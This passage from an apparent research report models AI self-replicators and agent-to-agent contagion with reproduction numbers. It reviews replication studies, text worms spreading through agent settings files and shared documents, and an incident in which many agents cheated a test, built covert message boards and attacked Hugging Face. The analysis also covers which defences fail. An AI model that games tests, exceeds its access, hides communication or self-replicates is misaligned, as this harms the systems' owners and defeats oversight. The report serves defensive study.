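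Small models did better when earlier copies left notes for later ones. Nolan reports that success at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later generations. If this improvement carried over to a real outbreak, the copying rate would rise as the population grew, and an estimate of R from the first few copies would be too low.

Zhou and Freeman expect such a replicator to be slow, with a doubling time of days. According to 虎嗅网's *AI安全的漏洞，可能就在你家* (2026), one set-up at the speed of the TV boxes would take 71 to 150 hours, or about three to six days, which helps to explain the slow pace. With unlimited targets and no removal, doubling every four days would still turn one copy into a million in 80 days. But the copies would have little computing power between them. According to the same article, two million such devices would match only about 40 H100s, a type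 of data-centre GPU.

Such a population would still be hard to shut down. Like the worm that Guan and colleagues built, it would have no central point of control, and the captured devices would belong to many different owners.

Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. The estimate extrapolates from a general index of model capability, which does not directly measure how well a model can spread. Saxton quotes them as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

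### Why laboratory success rates do not give R

R can be written as a product of four quantities:

R = L × a × v × s.

L is the average time a copy lasts before removal, and a is the number of attempts it makes per unit of time. Of those attempts, v is the share aimed at a machine that is reachable, has a weakness the copy can exploit and can support another copy. The chance that an attempt on such a machine succeeds is s. The laboratory tests measured s and gave some idea of a. Their designers provided suitable targets, which set v to 1 or close to it, and L was the length of the run.

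The missing quantities can change the answer completely. Take Qwen3.6-27B's success rate of a third, and suppose that each copy makes one attempt an hour:

| Share of attempts aimed at suitable machines (v) | R if copies last 10 days | R if copies last 1 day | R if copies last 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80 | 8 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 8 | 0.8 | 0.07 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.007 |

Companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant that Air and colleagues cite. That figure does not cover AI replicators, which might be easier to notice because they move very large files and use GPUs heavily. The table also assumes that an attempt on an unsuitable machine takes a full hour. A copy that could rule out such machines in seconds would do much better.

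Most objections from outside experts concern v. One is that most computers lack a chip powerful enough to run a language model, as the newsletter Import AI (2025) noted in discussing an earlier experiment. Air and colleagues largely accept this. They think the main obstacle to self-replication outside the laboratory is probably finding GPU servers that are both reachable and exploitable.

The TV boxes are a partial answer because there are far more cheap devices than GPU servers, but they raise v and lower a. Each attempt takes 71 to 150 hours instead of one, so there are about a hundredth as many attempts. If copies lasted equally long and succeeded equally often, suitable targets would have to be about a hundred times as common to give the same R.

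Critics also object that the researchers made the targets easy. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, pointed out that Anthropic's test machines required no password, and called the experiment "engineered to succeed", as Nolan reports. Zhou and Freeman treat their results as an upper bound for this reason. Palisade's targets each had one simple weakness and none of the usual defences. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly objected that these environments were easier to break into than a monitored company network. Monitoring would probably lower both s and L, so it could reduce R by more than it reduces the success rate.

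Kurtzer also objected that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs and that the programs had instructions to spread. This is a strong objection to the idea that the tests show AI systems escaping on their own initiative. Air and colleagues report that AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations. The objection matters much less if a person releases the worm, since the instruction can travel with each copy. In Palisade's three-continent test, each agent passed the original prompt to the next.

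A copy can still refuse its instructions to continue, which lowers R because that copy makes no further copies. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in none of the 114 runs against the second target but in 327 of the 421 against the third.

To estimate R, researchers would have to follow individual copies from installation to removal and count how many working copies each one made. Only copies from early in an outbreak would be useful, before targets become scarce. The test network would need a realistic mix of secure and vulnerable machines, and defenders trying to find the worm. Researchers would need a separate survey to estimate the share of suitable machines on the open internet, but this would not require releasing the worm. Some copies also make more working copies than others, and a few very productive ones could sustain an outbreak in which most copies fail.

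### Powerful exploits as a bottleneck

AI could also make worms more dangerous by helping people write conventional ones. Halstead and Righetti (2026) examined this possibility in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, written for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. They concluded that the main bottleneck is developing what they call elite exploits. An exploit is a way of taking advantage of a software flaw. An elite one works remotely against widely used software, gives the attacker a high level of control and does not need anyone to click on anything.

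Halstead and Righetti's main evidence is from 2017. Elite exploits developed by the US National Security Agency leaked in April, and within two months attackers had used them in the WannaCry and NotPetya worms. Halstead and Righetti estimate the damage at about $1 billion and $10 billion respectively. Once the hardest part of a worm was available, other people were able to build the rest.

In terms of R, an elite exploit raises v because it makes a large share of ordinary machines suitable targets. The worm does not need to run a language model, so the hardware objection does not apply and the worm can spread at network speed. But the worm depends on a particular flaw, so a patch can stop it.

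The worm that Guan and colleagues built, by contrast, needed no elite exploit. It relied on known flaws and poor configuration, so no single patch would stop it. Guan and colleagues argue that most real attacks also use known weaknesses. Those may be enough for a worm to spread through a neglected company network, but spreading across the internet, where suitable machines are sparser, probably depends more on powerful exploits. An AI worm that could develop elite exploits for itself would not be confined to neglected networks or stopped by a single patch.

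Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and forecasters what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months. Combined with the researchers' risk model, the answers suggest roughly $1 billion to $10 billion in additional damage a year. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round, so these are rough orders of magnitude. The median expert expected AI to reach that level in 2031, and the median forecaster expected it in 2029. Both forecasts were made before Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which was much better at developing exploits, and Halstead and Righetti now consider them conservative.

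### What each measure would change

Defenders could act on any of the four quantities. None of the three replication studies measured how a defence changes R, so the entries below are inferences from how the replicators worked.

| Measure | What it changes | Likely effect on a replicator |
|---|---|---|
| Patching one flaw | Share of suitable targets | Slows an adaptive worm; can reverse one that depends on that flaw |
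| Patching most known flaws | Share of suitable targets | Could reverse growth; unmeasured |
| Network segmentation | Targets within reach of each copy | Could reverse growth; unmeasured |
| Revoking credentials | Copying with stolen passwords; survival of copies that use a commercial model | Slows copies that carry their own weights; could reverse growth of those that rely on a provider; unmeasured |
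| Limits at cloud providers | Copying onto rented machines; survival there | Little effect on captured household devices; unmeasured for rented machines |
| Takedown of model downloads | Copying by replicators that fetch weights from a public site | Probably slows growth slightly |
| Disconnecting devices | Survival of copies | Reverses growth if fast enough; the required speed is unmeasured |

Patching lowers R in proportion to the share of machines it protects. If R is 3, defenders would have to secure more than two thirds of the suitable machines to bring it below 1. Against an adaptive worm, a machine is secure only if it has no other usable weakness. Patching also has to be quick, because the worm in Guan and colleagues' test readily used newly published flaws. In Halstead and Righetti's survey, the median respondent expected that giving trusted defenders a new model four months before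 its public release would reduce the risk from worms, but several respondents doubted that four months would be long enough.

Segmentation divides a network so that a machine in one part cannot freely contact machines in another. It could reverse growth without making any individual machine more secure. Suppose a worm captures every machine in a segment, and each captured machine starts an outbreak in 0.05 other segments on average. With 30 machines per segment, each captured segment starts outbreaks in 1.5 others on average (R = 1.5), so the worm keeps spreading. With 10 per segment, R is 0.5 and the worm dies out. Guan and colleagues used an undivided network, which they describe as the worst case. All copies of their worm also shared the passwords they found, so barriers that rely on passwords might let more outbreaks through than this example assumes.

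Changing stolen passwords would close some of those routes, but the worm had others. Revoking access to a commercial model matters more for a different kind of replicator. *Personality self-replicators* describes agents made of small text files, around 50 kilobytes in all, that tell a language model how to behave. Palisade's largest model had to transfer about 119 gigabytes of weights, more than two million times as much. The text files are far easier to copy, but the agent still needs a model to run on. If it uses a company's model, the company can cut off every copy it can identify, perhaps all at once. An agent that switched to an open-weight model would escape this control.

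Cloud providers have most influence over replicators that rent their computers. Air and colleagues put the price of a GPU suitable for the smaller Qwen models at $1 to $2 an hour, so each copy would need $24 to $48 a day and would disappear when its money ran out. Identity checks and spending limits could make new copies harder to start, but it is unclear how much they would help, since AISI found that models were already good at dealing with providers' websites. Providers could also shut down captured machines in their own data centres, but they would have to distinguish a replicator's large transfers and heavy GPU use from customers' normal work.

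Removing a model from public download sites would probably do little once a replicator was spreading. In most of Palisade's successful runs, the agent copied the weights from the machine it was already on instead of downloading them. The median respondent in Halstead and Righetti's survey did expect closed models with safeguards, whose weights are never released, to carry less risk than openly released models.

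Disconnecting or cleaning a device removes a copy. But surviving copies can recapture a cleaned machine, as Guan and colleagues note, unless someone also fixes the weakness that let them in. How quickly copies must be removed depends on how fast the replicator works. If it tries to copy itself every hour, succeeds a third of the time, and has unlimited suitable targets, R falls below 1 only if copies last less than three hours on average.

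A replicator on TV boxes would give defenders much more time. It might also be fragile, because a model split across 15 boxes stops working if one drops out and no spare replaces it. Suppose each box has a 2% chance of going offline each day. A group of 15 would last about 3.3 days on average. If setting up a new group took three to six days and always worked, R, the average number of new groups each group sets up, would be between about 0.5 and 1.1, even with no one looking for the copies. A smaller model that fitted on one box would last 50 days on average at the same 2% rate, and ordinary unplugging would no longer be enough to stop it.

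## Unsafe behaviour that passes between running agents

Agent contagion is a cascading failure in which one agent's bad output becomes another agent's input. The agents it reaches are already running, so it doesn't have to get a model working on every machine it captures, as a replicator does. It moves no weights, so it needs no spare GPUs or large file transfers and can spread as fast as agents read each other's messages.

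Cleaning an agent also achieves less than cleaning and patching a machine. Operators can clear an agent's memory or start a new session, but the underlying model stays the same and will probably respond to the same instructions the same way. A cleaned agent is therefore susceptible again, and an outbreak with R above 1 settles at an endemic level.

*Agent Smith* (Gu et al., 2024) presented an early model of unsafe behaviour spreading between agents. It simulated agents that chatted in random pairs, where an image in one agent's memory could make it misbehave and pass the image on. Only one agent in each pair sent images, so an infected agent could pass the image on in half of the rounds on average. If β is the chance that a transfer infects the recipient, and γ is the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round, the reproduction number R is β/(2γ). The outbreak dies out only if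 β is at most twice γ. If β is 80%, for example, at least 40% of infected agents would have to recover in every round.

### A worm made of text

*AgentWorm* tested a worm on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents that had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. The worm consists of written instructions. An infected agent persuades another agent to save them in a settings file, which the second agent reads whenever it starts. Restarting the agent five times did not remove the instructions in any of the 90 trials that tested this.

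The researchers ran 2,250 trials on a private network with agents based on five models. A trial counted as a success if the new agent saved the instructions, carried out the attack they contained after a restart, and passed them on in a later conversation. The overall success rate was 63%, and rates for individual models ranged from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5.

The paper then projects how the worm would spread among 40,000 agents if each had five contacts per cycle of interaction. At the measured success rates, the first infected agent would infect between 2 and 4.2 others in one cycle. The paper calls these numbers R₀, but they count infections in one cycle, whereas R₀ counts infections over the whole time an agent stays infected. If operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, an agent stays infected for 20 cycles on average, so R is much higher.

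Let n be the number of others that an infected agent infects per cycle, and g the share of infected agents that operators clean per cycle. The paper converts both into continuous rates, which gives

R = ln(1 + n) / −ln(1 − g).

With 5% cleaning, R is between 21 and 32. The endemic level, 1 − 1/R, falls slowly as cleaning improves:

| Infected agents cleaned per cycle | Share infected at 40% success | Share infected at 84% success |
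|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 97% |
| 25% | 74% | 83% |
| 50% | 37% | 58% |
| 67% | 0% | 33% |
| 81% | 0% | 0% |

The rows for 5% and 50% agree with the paper's ranges of 95–97% and 37–58%. The paper does not give the cleaning rate that would clear the worm, but it can be calculated from the same formula. By the end of a cycle, one infected agent has become three at the lowest success rate and 5.2 at the highest. To get back to one, operators have to clean two thirds of the infected agents in the first case and 81% in the second, so a tenfold increase in cleaning, from 5% to 50%, is still only a partial measure.

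Even these cleaning rates assume that operators catch agents infected during the same cycle. If operators could clean only the agents already infected when the cycle began, each of those would infect between 2 and 4.2 others before being cleaned, and no cleaning rate would stop the growth.

The projection also assumes that every agent has the same number of contacts, that every contact is equally likely to succeed, and that cleaned agents are as susceptible as before. The researchers expect slower spread in practice because people might notice the requests to change settings, other traffic would dilute the worm's messages, and some operators use stricter settings than the default. The instructions also degraded when agents had to rewrite them, and those chains averaged 3.0 hops out of a possible five, compared with 4.1 for chains that passed on a link and 4.8 for chains that passed on a ready-made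 file.

The projection is probably too low because its success rate counts only agents that also carried out the attack, and an agent can spread the worm without doing so. Agents based on Kimi-K2.5 passed the instructions on in 55% of trials. Using 55% instead of 40% raises the endemic level under 50% cleaning from 37% to 48%, and the cleaning rate needed to clear the worm from 67% to 73%.

#### Defences against the worm

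A defence that stops agents from carrying out an attack may not stop them from passing it on. When the researchers limited agents to a short list of harmless commands, no attack succeeded, but agents still passed the worm on in 70% of trials, compared with 76% before the restriction. An operator who counted only completed attacks would wrongly conclude that the restriction had contained the worm.

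Written warnings in the agents' instructions helped only partly. The most specific set reduced the success rate from 65% to 37% across four models. With 5% cleaning, R would still be about 20, so the formula gives an endemic level of about 95% instead of 96.5%.

Running the agents' tools in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, worked in every trial. In OpenClaw's version, changes to files disappear when the session ends, so the worm could not alter the settings file. OpenClaw already offered this option, but none of the 82 configuration files the researchers found on GitHub and could analyse had it turned on.

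A sandbox protects only the agent that has it, so R depends on how many agents have one. At the average success rate, if operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, more than 98% of agents would need a sandbox to bring R below 1. If operators cleaned half of the infected agents per cycle, about 68% would be enough.

Limiting contacts works in a similar way. In the paper's projection, the outbreak dies out if each agent has only one contact per cycle and operators clean half of the infected agents. By the same formula, about 90% of agents would be left infected if operators kept the contact limit but cleaned only 5% of infected agents, and about 51% if they cleaned half but allowed five contacts per cycle.

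### Spread through shared documents

Unsafe instructions can spread between agents that do not communicate directly. *Share-Borne AI Virus* studied personal assistants connected only by the files their users exchanged. An assistant reads an infected report, stores the instructions in its memory, and later writes them into a new document that another user's assistant reads. In the main experiments, infected assistants also sent new documents to the attacker's server, which inserted a fresh copy of the instructions.

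The early reproduction numbers (R) of 1.3 to 2.1 come from 12 simulations, in which four models each ran on three networks of 30 assistants. The virus eventually reached between 60% and 100% of the assistants. These values are better evidence than the *AgentWorm* projection in one respect, because the researchers traced which assistant infected which instead of assuming a number of contacts. But they arranged the exchange of documents so that outbreaks would neither die out nor trivially reach everyone. The values therefore partly reflect this design, and R in a real workplace could be quite different.

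Assistants' limited exposure to infected documents slowed the spread more than their resistance did. In a larger set of simulations with 3 to 12 assistants each, an assistant that read an infected document adopted the attacker's goal in 69% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. But only 18% to 55% of the documents that uninfected assistants read were infected. In the 30-assistant networks, infections rose roughly linearly, by about one every two time steps. R fell without any defence as uninfected assistants ran out, but in a larger population this decline would start only after many more infections.

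Spread was also uneven. Of the infected assistants, 53% infected no others, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of all transmissions. If this pattern held early in an outbreak and defenders could block those 20% in advance, R would fall from between 1.3 and 2.1 to between 0.4 and 0.65. Blocking a random 20% would leave it between about 1.0 and 1.7. Defenders might be able to guess which assistants would spread the most, since the three largest spreaders were each the most widely read assistant in their simulation.

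Infected documents make it hard to tell when an outbreak is over. One document directly infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps, and 22 of the 30 infections in that simulation traced back to it. Some chains of infection stopped for more than 20 steps and then resumed when an assistant opened an old file. Resetting every assistant's memory would not prevent this, because the files could restart the outbreak.

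The paper directly tests one defence, a classifier that checks whether an instruction about to enter an assistant's memory seems to come from someone other than the user. It flagged all the infected memories from the main attack, but also 4 of 24 harmless ones that resembled instructions. The researchers did not measure how the classifier would affect R in a running network. They also propose, but did not test, restricting which outside servers an assistant can contact, asking users to confirm uploads, and screening widely shared files first.

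A separate experiment gives some idea of what cutting off the attacker's server might achieve. The infection could still spread when assistants had to reproduce the instructions without the server. A single infected document reached 21% of them on average, and the infection passed from the first assistant to a second in 30% of runs. This experiment used a different model from the main experiments, so comparing the results does not cleanly measure the defence's effect.

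### Starting an outbreak and joining one

An attacker started the outbreaks in both of those studies. An agent can also start one by itself, for example by looking for restricted answers when its task is too hard. Wu and colleagues at Tencent argue that agents may rarely start such a plan but readily follow one that another agent has begun.

They tested the second half of this idea with 20 scenarios covering work such as software releases, medical communication and refunds. Each agent faced every scenario in three forms: an ordinary task, a direct request to do something prohibited, and a record of unfinished work that ended just before the prohibited action, with an instruction to continue. A protected log recorded whether the agent then carried out the action.

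| Model | Harm on ordinary tasks | Harm after a direct request | Harm after exposure to unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

A developer who tested these models only on ordinary tasks would have seen almost no harm. A developer who tested them with direct requests would have underestimated how often three of the four would continue another agent's unsafe work.

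R depends on handoffs between agents and adoption of the unsafe behaviour, not on how often a first failure occurs. If a company's agents make 100,000 decisions a day and start something unsafe in one decision out of a million, a first failure would occur every ten days on average. Better training that made first failures ten times rarer would lengthen the average interval to 100 days, but an outbreak would grow just as fast once it started.

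Preventing first failures is still worthwhile, but how much it helps depends on R. When R is below 1, each first failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) cases in total, or five if R is 0.8, so making first failures ten times rarer cuts the total harm tenfold. When R is above 1, the same reduction mostly postpones the first large outbreak and makes later ones less frequent.

The study tested only a single handoff, with one run per scenario and model, so it did not observe an outbreak. A modified version of Qwen with weakened refusals wrote the unsafe records, and real messages between agents might be less persuasive. The low rates on ordinary tasks are uncertain, since zero failures in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. But if carrying out the action is a reasonable indicator of adoption, R would exceed 1 once unsafe sessions passed on their plans more than 2.5 times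 on average before removal, even with the most resistant of the four models.

Another test suggests that the form of a handoff affects whether unsafe behaviour passes to the next agent. When Wu and colleagues cut the unsafe records short, DeepSeek-V4-Flash carried out none of the prohibited actions in 60 runs, compared with 17 of 20 runs when the record was complete. GLM-5.3-Flash carried them out in 6 of the 22 runs whose records ended with a complete action, and in none of the 38 whose records broke off in text or reasoning. Removing unfinished actions before passing work to another agent might make that agent less likely to adopt the unsafe behaviour. Wu and colleagues did not test this as a defence, and many of the DeepSeek runs timed out.

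### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an unauthorised attack that none of them had been assigned. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes meant to keep them apart. But the agents shared a store of software packages, and some found that they could leave messages there.

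Two detailed accounts appeared in August: OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out its investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, so its counts are approximate.

About 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Many seem to have gone there because their tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents first looked for ways to trick the scoring system. Some then attacked Hugging Face to try to find out how the scoring worked, and about 700 agents eventually joined the attack.

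The board grew quickly at first. METR counted 53 agents posting within three hours of the first message, but only 76 after six hours. Many more joined when OpenAI launched further batches of agents on 10 and 11 July. On 11 July, once one agent had shown that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, the share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours.

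That is close to the top of the 40–95% range that Wu and colleagues measured, but the two are not directly comparable. The agents on the board had already joined an effort to cheat, and about 95% of those in the attack ran on the same internal research model.

R would be difficult to calculate for this incident. Every agent on the board could read every post, so a new participant rarely had one identifiable source. Some agents also independently found ways to communicate, because they had similar tasks and used the same package store. Those agents were new first failures, and counting them as transmissions would inflate R.

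#### What OpenAI stopped, and when

The first warnings came weeks before the attack. Agents had been leaving messages in the package store since May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity late that month. The main responses came in this order:

| Date (2026) | Response or event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a test run that is using the store as a message board; they let it continue | Activity continues |
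| 5–6 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the store offline, revokes the agents' credentials and rebuilds it | The old message board disappears |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests | Agents reach the internet and set up a new board on 8 July |
| 12 July | Many agents stop running at once, for unknown reasons | Activity falls sharply |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off access | The attack on Hugging Face ends |
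| 19 July | A new alert arrives; OpenAI starts stopping the test runs five and a half hours later | Active agents begin to shut down |
| 20 July | OpenAI disables 311 message areas, removes 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, blocks new runs and cuts network access | Communication routes close |
| 23–25 July | OpenAI shuts down the research model's family, locks its weights and stops further training | New sessions can no longer start from these models |
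| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version of the model | The last known running version stops |

The rebuild of 5–6 July was the only early step that clearly interrupted the spread, but like deleting copies once, it did not prevent the spread from resuming. It erased the messages and closed the flaw that agents had used to gain control of the store, and three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new store failed on 6 July. But agents found another flaw, and a new message board appeared about two and a half days after the rebuilt store came online. OpenAI had paused the tests for part of that time, so the delay probably overstates what the technical fixes achieved.

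Removing the messages also left in place the agents' tendency to look for such channels, so first failures could still occur. OpenAI said that it had trained the research model while the earlier message board existed, and that the training had rewarded some unauthorised collaboration. The plan passed between running agents in July without any change to their weights, but earlier training had probably made new agents more likely to start or join a board.

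OpenAI took two steps before the attack, but neither stopped it. A large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, so activity had already fallen when Hugging Face cut off access. METR thinks an outside process probably killed these agents, but does not know which one. Crediting the decline to containment or to the agents correcting themselves would be a mistake.

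Hugging Face's security team and AI agents had detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI contacted the company, as OpenAI acknowledged in an earlier statement. Hugging Face disclosed the incident on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July, while investigating the previous day's alert.

That alert came from a separate wave of activity, an example of reseeding. Agents based on a different internal model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access. They did not need contact with the earlier agents. If OpenAI had stopped every agent on 13 July but left those files in place, a later test could still have restarted the problem.

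OpenAI's later response dealt first with the running agents, then the routes between them, and finally the models that new agents could start from. Stopping the running agents first makes sense, because they can cause further damage while staff look for the rest. The other steps were also necessary because a week passed between the mass exit and the alert.

OpenAI also reports that its usual production software and instructions can reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test by a factor of more than 100. This would make first failures much rarer. But R depends on how agents under the same instructions would respond to a board where hundreds of others had already joined an attack, and the result does not show this.

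### Cascades that outrun people

*AgentWorm* projects that a population of Minimax-M2.5 agents nears its endemic level of infection in seven or eight cycles, but the length of a cycle depends on how often agents interact. If agents interact once a day, operators have about a week to respond. At one interaction a minute, they have about eight minutes, and to clear the worm they would have to find and clean 81% of infected agents every minute, which only software could do.

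The July incident fell between these extremes. The agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, according to Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher who worked on the investigation. They went from running commands on one Hugging Face server to having administrator access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July.

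The human response was slower. The decision to take the package store offline came eight days after the June alert, and OpenAI started stopping runs five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July. In the main board's first three hours, the number of agents posting on it had doubled about every 31 minutes on average. At that pace, a delay of five and a half hours would allow more than ten doublings. The board's growth did not stay that fast, but a cascade with more agents to recruit might keep up that pace.

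Slowing such a cascade could make a human response useful. If its doubling time were ten times as long, about five hours, the number of affected agents would only roughly double before staff began to act. Faster decisions have a similar effect. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting dangerous behaviour, and it expects them to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. The number of affected agents would double about twice in that hour at the board's initial pace.

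OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A day is long enough to act if people treat the alert as a reason to stop. In June they had a correct alert and eight days to act on it, but the run continued.

In much faster cascades, only automatic systems can use the time gained. A threat that doubles every second grows from one case to a million in about 20 seconds. Slowing it tenfold stretches this to 200 seconds, which is too short for anyone to investigate an alert but long enough for software to suspend messages or isolate agents. An automatic five-second pause interrupted futures trading in a similar way during the crash of May 2010. Operators would have to authorise such a response in advance and accept some false alarms. Short blocks that lift automatically, like those Zou and colleagues tested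 against computer worms, would limit the disruption from false alarms.

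## When one threshold is not enough to describe the threat

A value of R measured on a few copies is a good guide to a larger population only if each copy's success does not depend on how many others there are, all copies are alike and the defences stay the same. If one of these conditions fails, a threat that shrank in every test can grow after release. R can also overstate the threat, because a single deletion may be enough to end a growing population.

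### Agents that do better in larger groups

Cooperating agents can divide up a search for weaknesses and share what they find, so a large group may break in where a small one fails. Crawley and Tanaka model this by replacing each agent's separate attempts with a joint one. All N agents work on the same attempt, which succeeds with probability p(N). A success adds κN agents, and over the same period the population loses μN, so

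R = κp(N)/μ.

The population grows when p(N) exceeds μ/κ, the ratio of losses to the gains from a success. For independent agents, R was the same at every population size, but here it rises with N.

To find p(N), Crawley and Tanaka treat a break-in as a search through a branching tree of possible steps. They assume that searching a little deeper solves a fixed share of the cases that would otherwise fail, that each extra level multiplies the work by a fixed factor, and that N agents do N times the useful work of one. The depth a group can reach then grows with the logarithm of N. Since the chance of failure falls exponentially with depth, it falls as a power of N:

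1 − p(N) = (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β).

N₀ is a group size that someone has tested, p₀ is its success rate, and β measures how much a group gains from extra members. The critical population size is the N at which p(N) equals μ/κ:

N_crit = N₀ × [(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β).

In the paper's example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds a success rate of 10%. The ratio of losses to gains is 0.20 and β is 0.035. R is therefore 0.5 for the tested group, which would shrink. But each doubling of the population lowers the chance of failure by 2.4%, and after nearly five doublings it falls from 90% to 80%. The critical size is 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 463. A population above that size grows even though no agent has become more capable.

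Suppose that defenders now raise the ratio of losses to gains from 0.20 to 0.25, either by removing 25% more agents or by cutting the number added after each success by 20%. This lowers R by a fifth at every size and raises the critical size to about 2,900:

| Agents | R at a ratio of 0.20 | R at a ratio of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 400 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 1.11 | 0.89 |
| 2,000 | 1.20 | 0.96 |
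| 5,000 | 1.32 | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | 1.41 | 1.13 |

With the measure in place, a growing population of 2,000 starts to decline, while one of 5,000 keeps growing. The same measure can therefore reverse the threat if defenders adopt it early but only slow it if they adopt it late. Defenders who act late still have a chance in this example, because the required ratio rises slowly with population size, from 0.24 for 2,000 agents to 0.28 for 10,000 and 0.39 for a million.

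A single deletion can also reverse the growth, rather than only delay it as it would if the rates were constant. Cutting the population from 1,000 to 400 takes it below the critical size of 463, and it then declines on average without further measures.

At 400 agents, however, R is still 0.98, and luck matters a great deal when all the agents share one attempt. Suppose a success adds half as many agents as already exist, and 10% drop out during each attempt. The next attempt has about a 20% chance of succeeding, and one success would take the population from 400 to 560, back above the threshold. A population cut to 100 would need at least five successes to recover. Defenders who rely on a single deletion should therefore aim well below the estimated critical size.

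#### How far to trust the critical size

The model depends heavily on the assumption that each success adds agents in proportion to the number already there. That could happen if the group broke into a large cloud provider and every member could start new agents in parallel. But if each success gave access to only a fixed number of machines, losses would eventually overtake additions as the population grew. Crawley and Tanaka also assume a fixed mix of agents and, as in their simpler model, a constant loss rate and no shortage of computing power. If larger groups were easier to detect, the extra losses could cancel their advantage.

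They also consider other ways in which useful work might grow with numbers. The middle column below gives their results for the original ratio, and the last column applies their formulas to the higher one:

| How useful work grows with numbers | Sizes that grow at a ratio of 0.20 | Sizes that grow at a ratio of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | Above 463 | Above about 2,900 |
| More slowly (as N to the power 0.72) | Above about 1,700 | Above about 22,000 |
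| Levels off, on a scale of 1,500 agents | Above about 550 | None |
| Peaks at 1,500 agents, then falls | About 760 to 2,600 | None |

If communication between agents becomes a bottleneck, the same modest measure stops growth in a population of any size; otherwise, a large enough population keeps growing despite it. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth.

OpenAI has published results for groups of up to 16 agents on cybersecurity tasks. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to the results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on an exploit-writing test and got values from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, those values would put the critical size between about 90 and about 1,800. Each fit uses only three points, and writing an exploit is only part of setting up a new agent.

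The general shape has somewhat better support. Crawley and Tanaka cite a study in which success at reproducing software rose with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024. But no one knows the ratio of losses to gains for any real population of AI agents, so 463 is an illustration and should not be used as a safety limit.

The gap in testing matters because OpenAI has already run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, more than 600 times the largest group in those cybersecurity results. Crawley and Tanaka propose "population pacing", in which developers gradually increase the number of agents in a controlled environment and measure how success changes. Developers would repeat the measurements for each new generation of models, since more capable agents would have a lower critical size.

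### Mixtures that grow when their parts shrink

R can also mislead when a population contains copies of different kinds. Suppose there are two kinds, A and B, and each copy leaves an average of 0.5 successors of its own kind and 0.8 of the other. An evaluator who counted only successors of the same kind would conclude that both kinds were halving every generation, but each copy leaves an average of 1.3 successors in total. If the first generation is 100 copies of A, the second has 50 of A and 80 of B, and the third has 89 of A and 80 of B, so the total grows from 100 to 130 to 169.

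The virus that spread through shared documents has this structure, and its two kinds are assistants and documents. It passed from one assistant to another only through documents, so a count of direct transmissions between assistants would have been zero.

Let a and d be the numbers that the two kinds leave of their own kind, and b and c the numbers that they leave of each other. If a and d are both below 1, the mixture grows when

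bc > (1 − a)(1 − d).

In the example, 0.64 exceeds 0.25. The condition also requires each kind to produce the other. In the tests by Air and colleagues, Claude Opus could install Qwen but Qwen could not install Opus, so one of the two cross terms was zero. Such a mixture can keep growing only if one kind can sustain itself.

Defenders can use the same condition. If they cut the number of B copies that each A copy produces from 0.8 to below about 0.31, the whole mixture declines, even if B copies keep producing A copies at the same rate. This may be easier than lowering all four numbers.

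A careful test of kind A in isolation would have noticed the B copies it was producing. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, gives an example that even a careful test would miss. Two lineages produce only their own kind, but each reproduces better when the other is common. One might supply stolen credentials, for instance, and the other computing power. If x is the number of copies in the partner lineage, in thousands, each copy leaves

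0.75 + 0.75x/(1 + x)

successors on average. On its own, a lineage of 1,000 copies shrinks to about 13 in 15 generations. Together, two lineages of 1,000 grow to a total of about 128,000 in the same time. If both lineages start below 250, however, both shrink, so this mixture has a critical size as well. At equal numbers, it is 500 copies of each.

The two isolated tests would correctly give an R of 0.75, but they would not show what happens when the lineages meet. Testing the lineages together in small numbers would not show this either. None of the replication experiments described earlier tested for this kind of mutual help, so it is unclear how common it would be.

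### Controls that fail when used in turn

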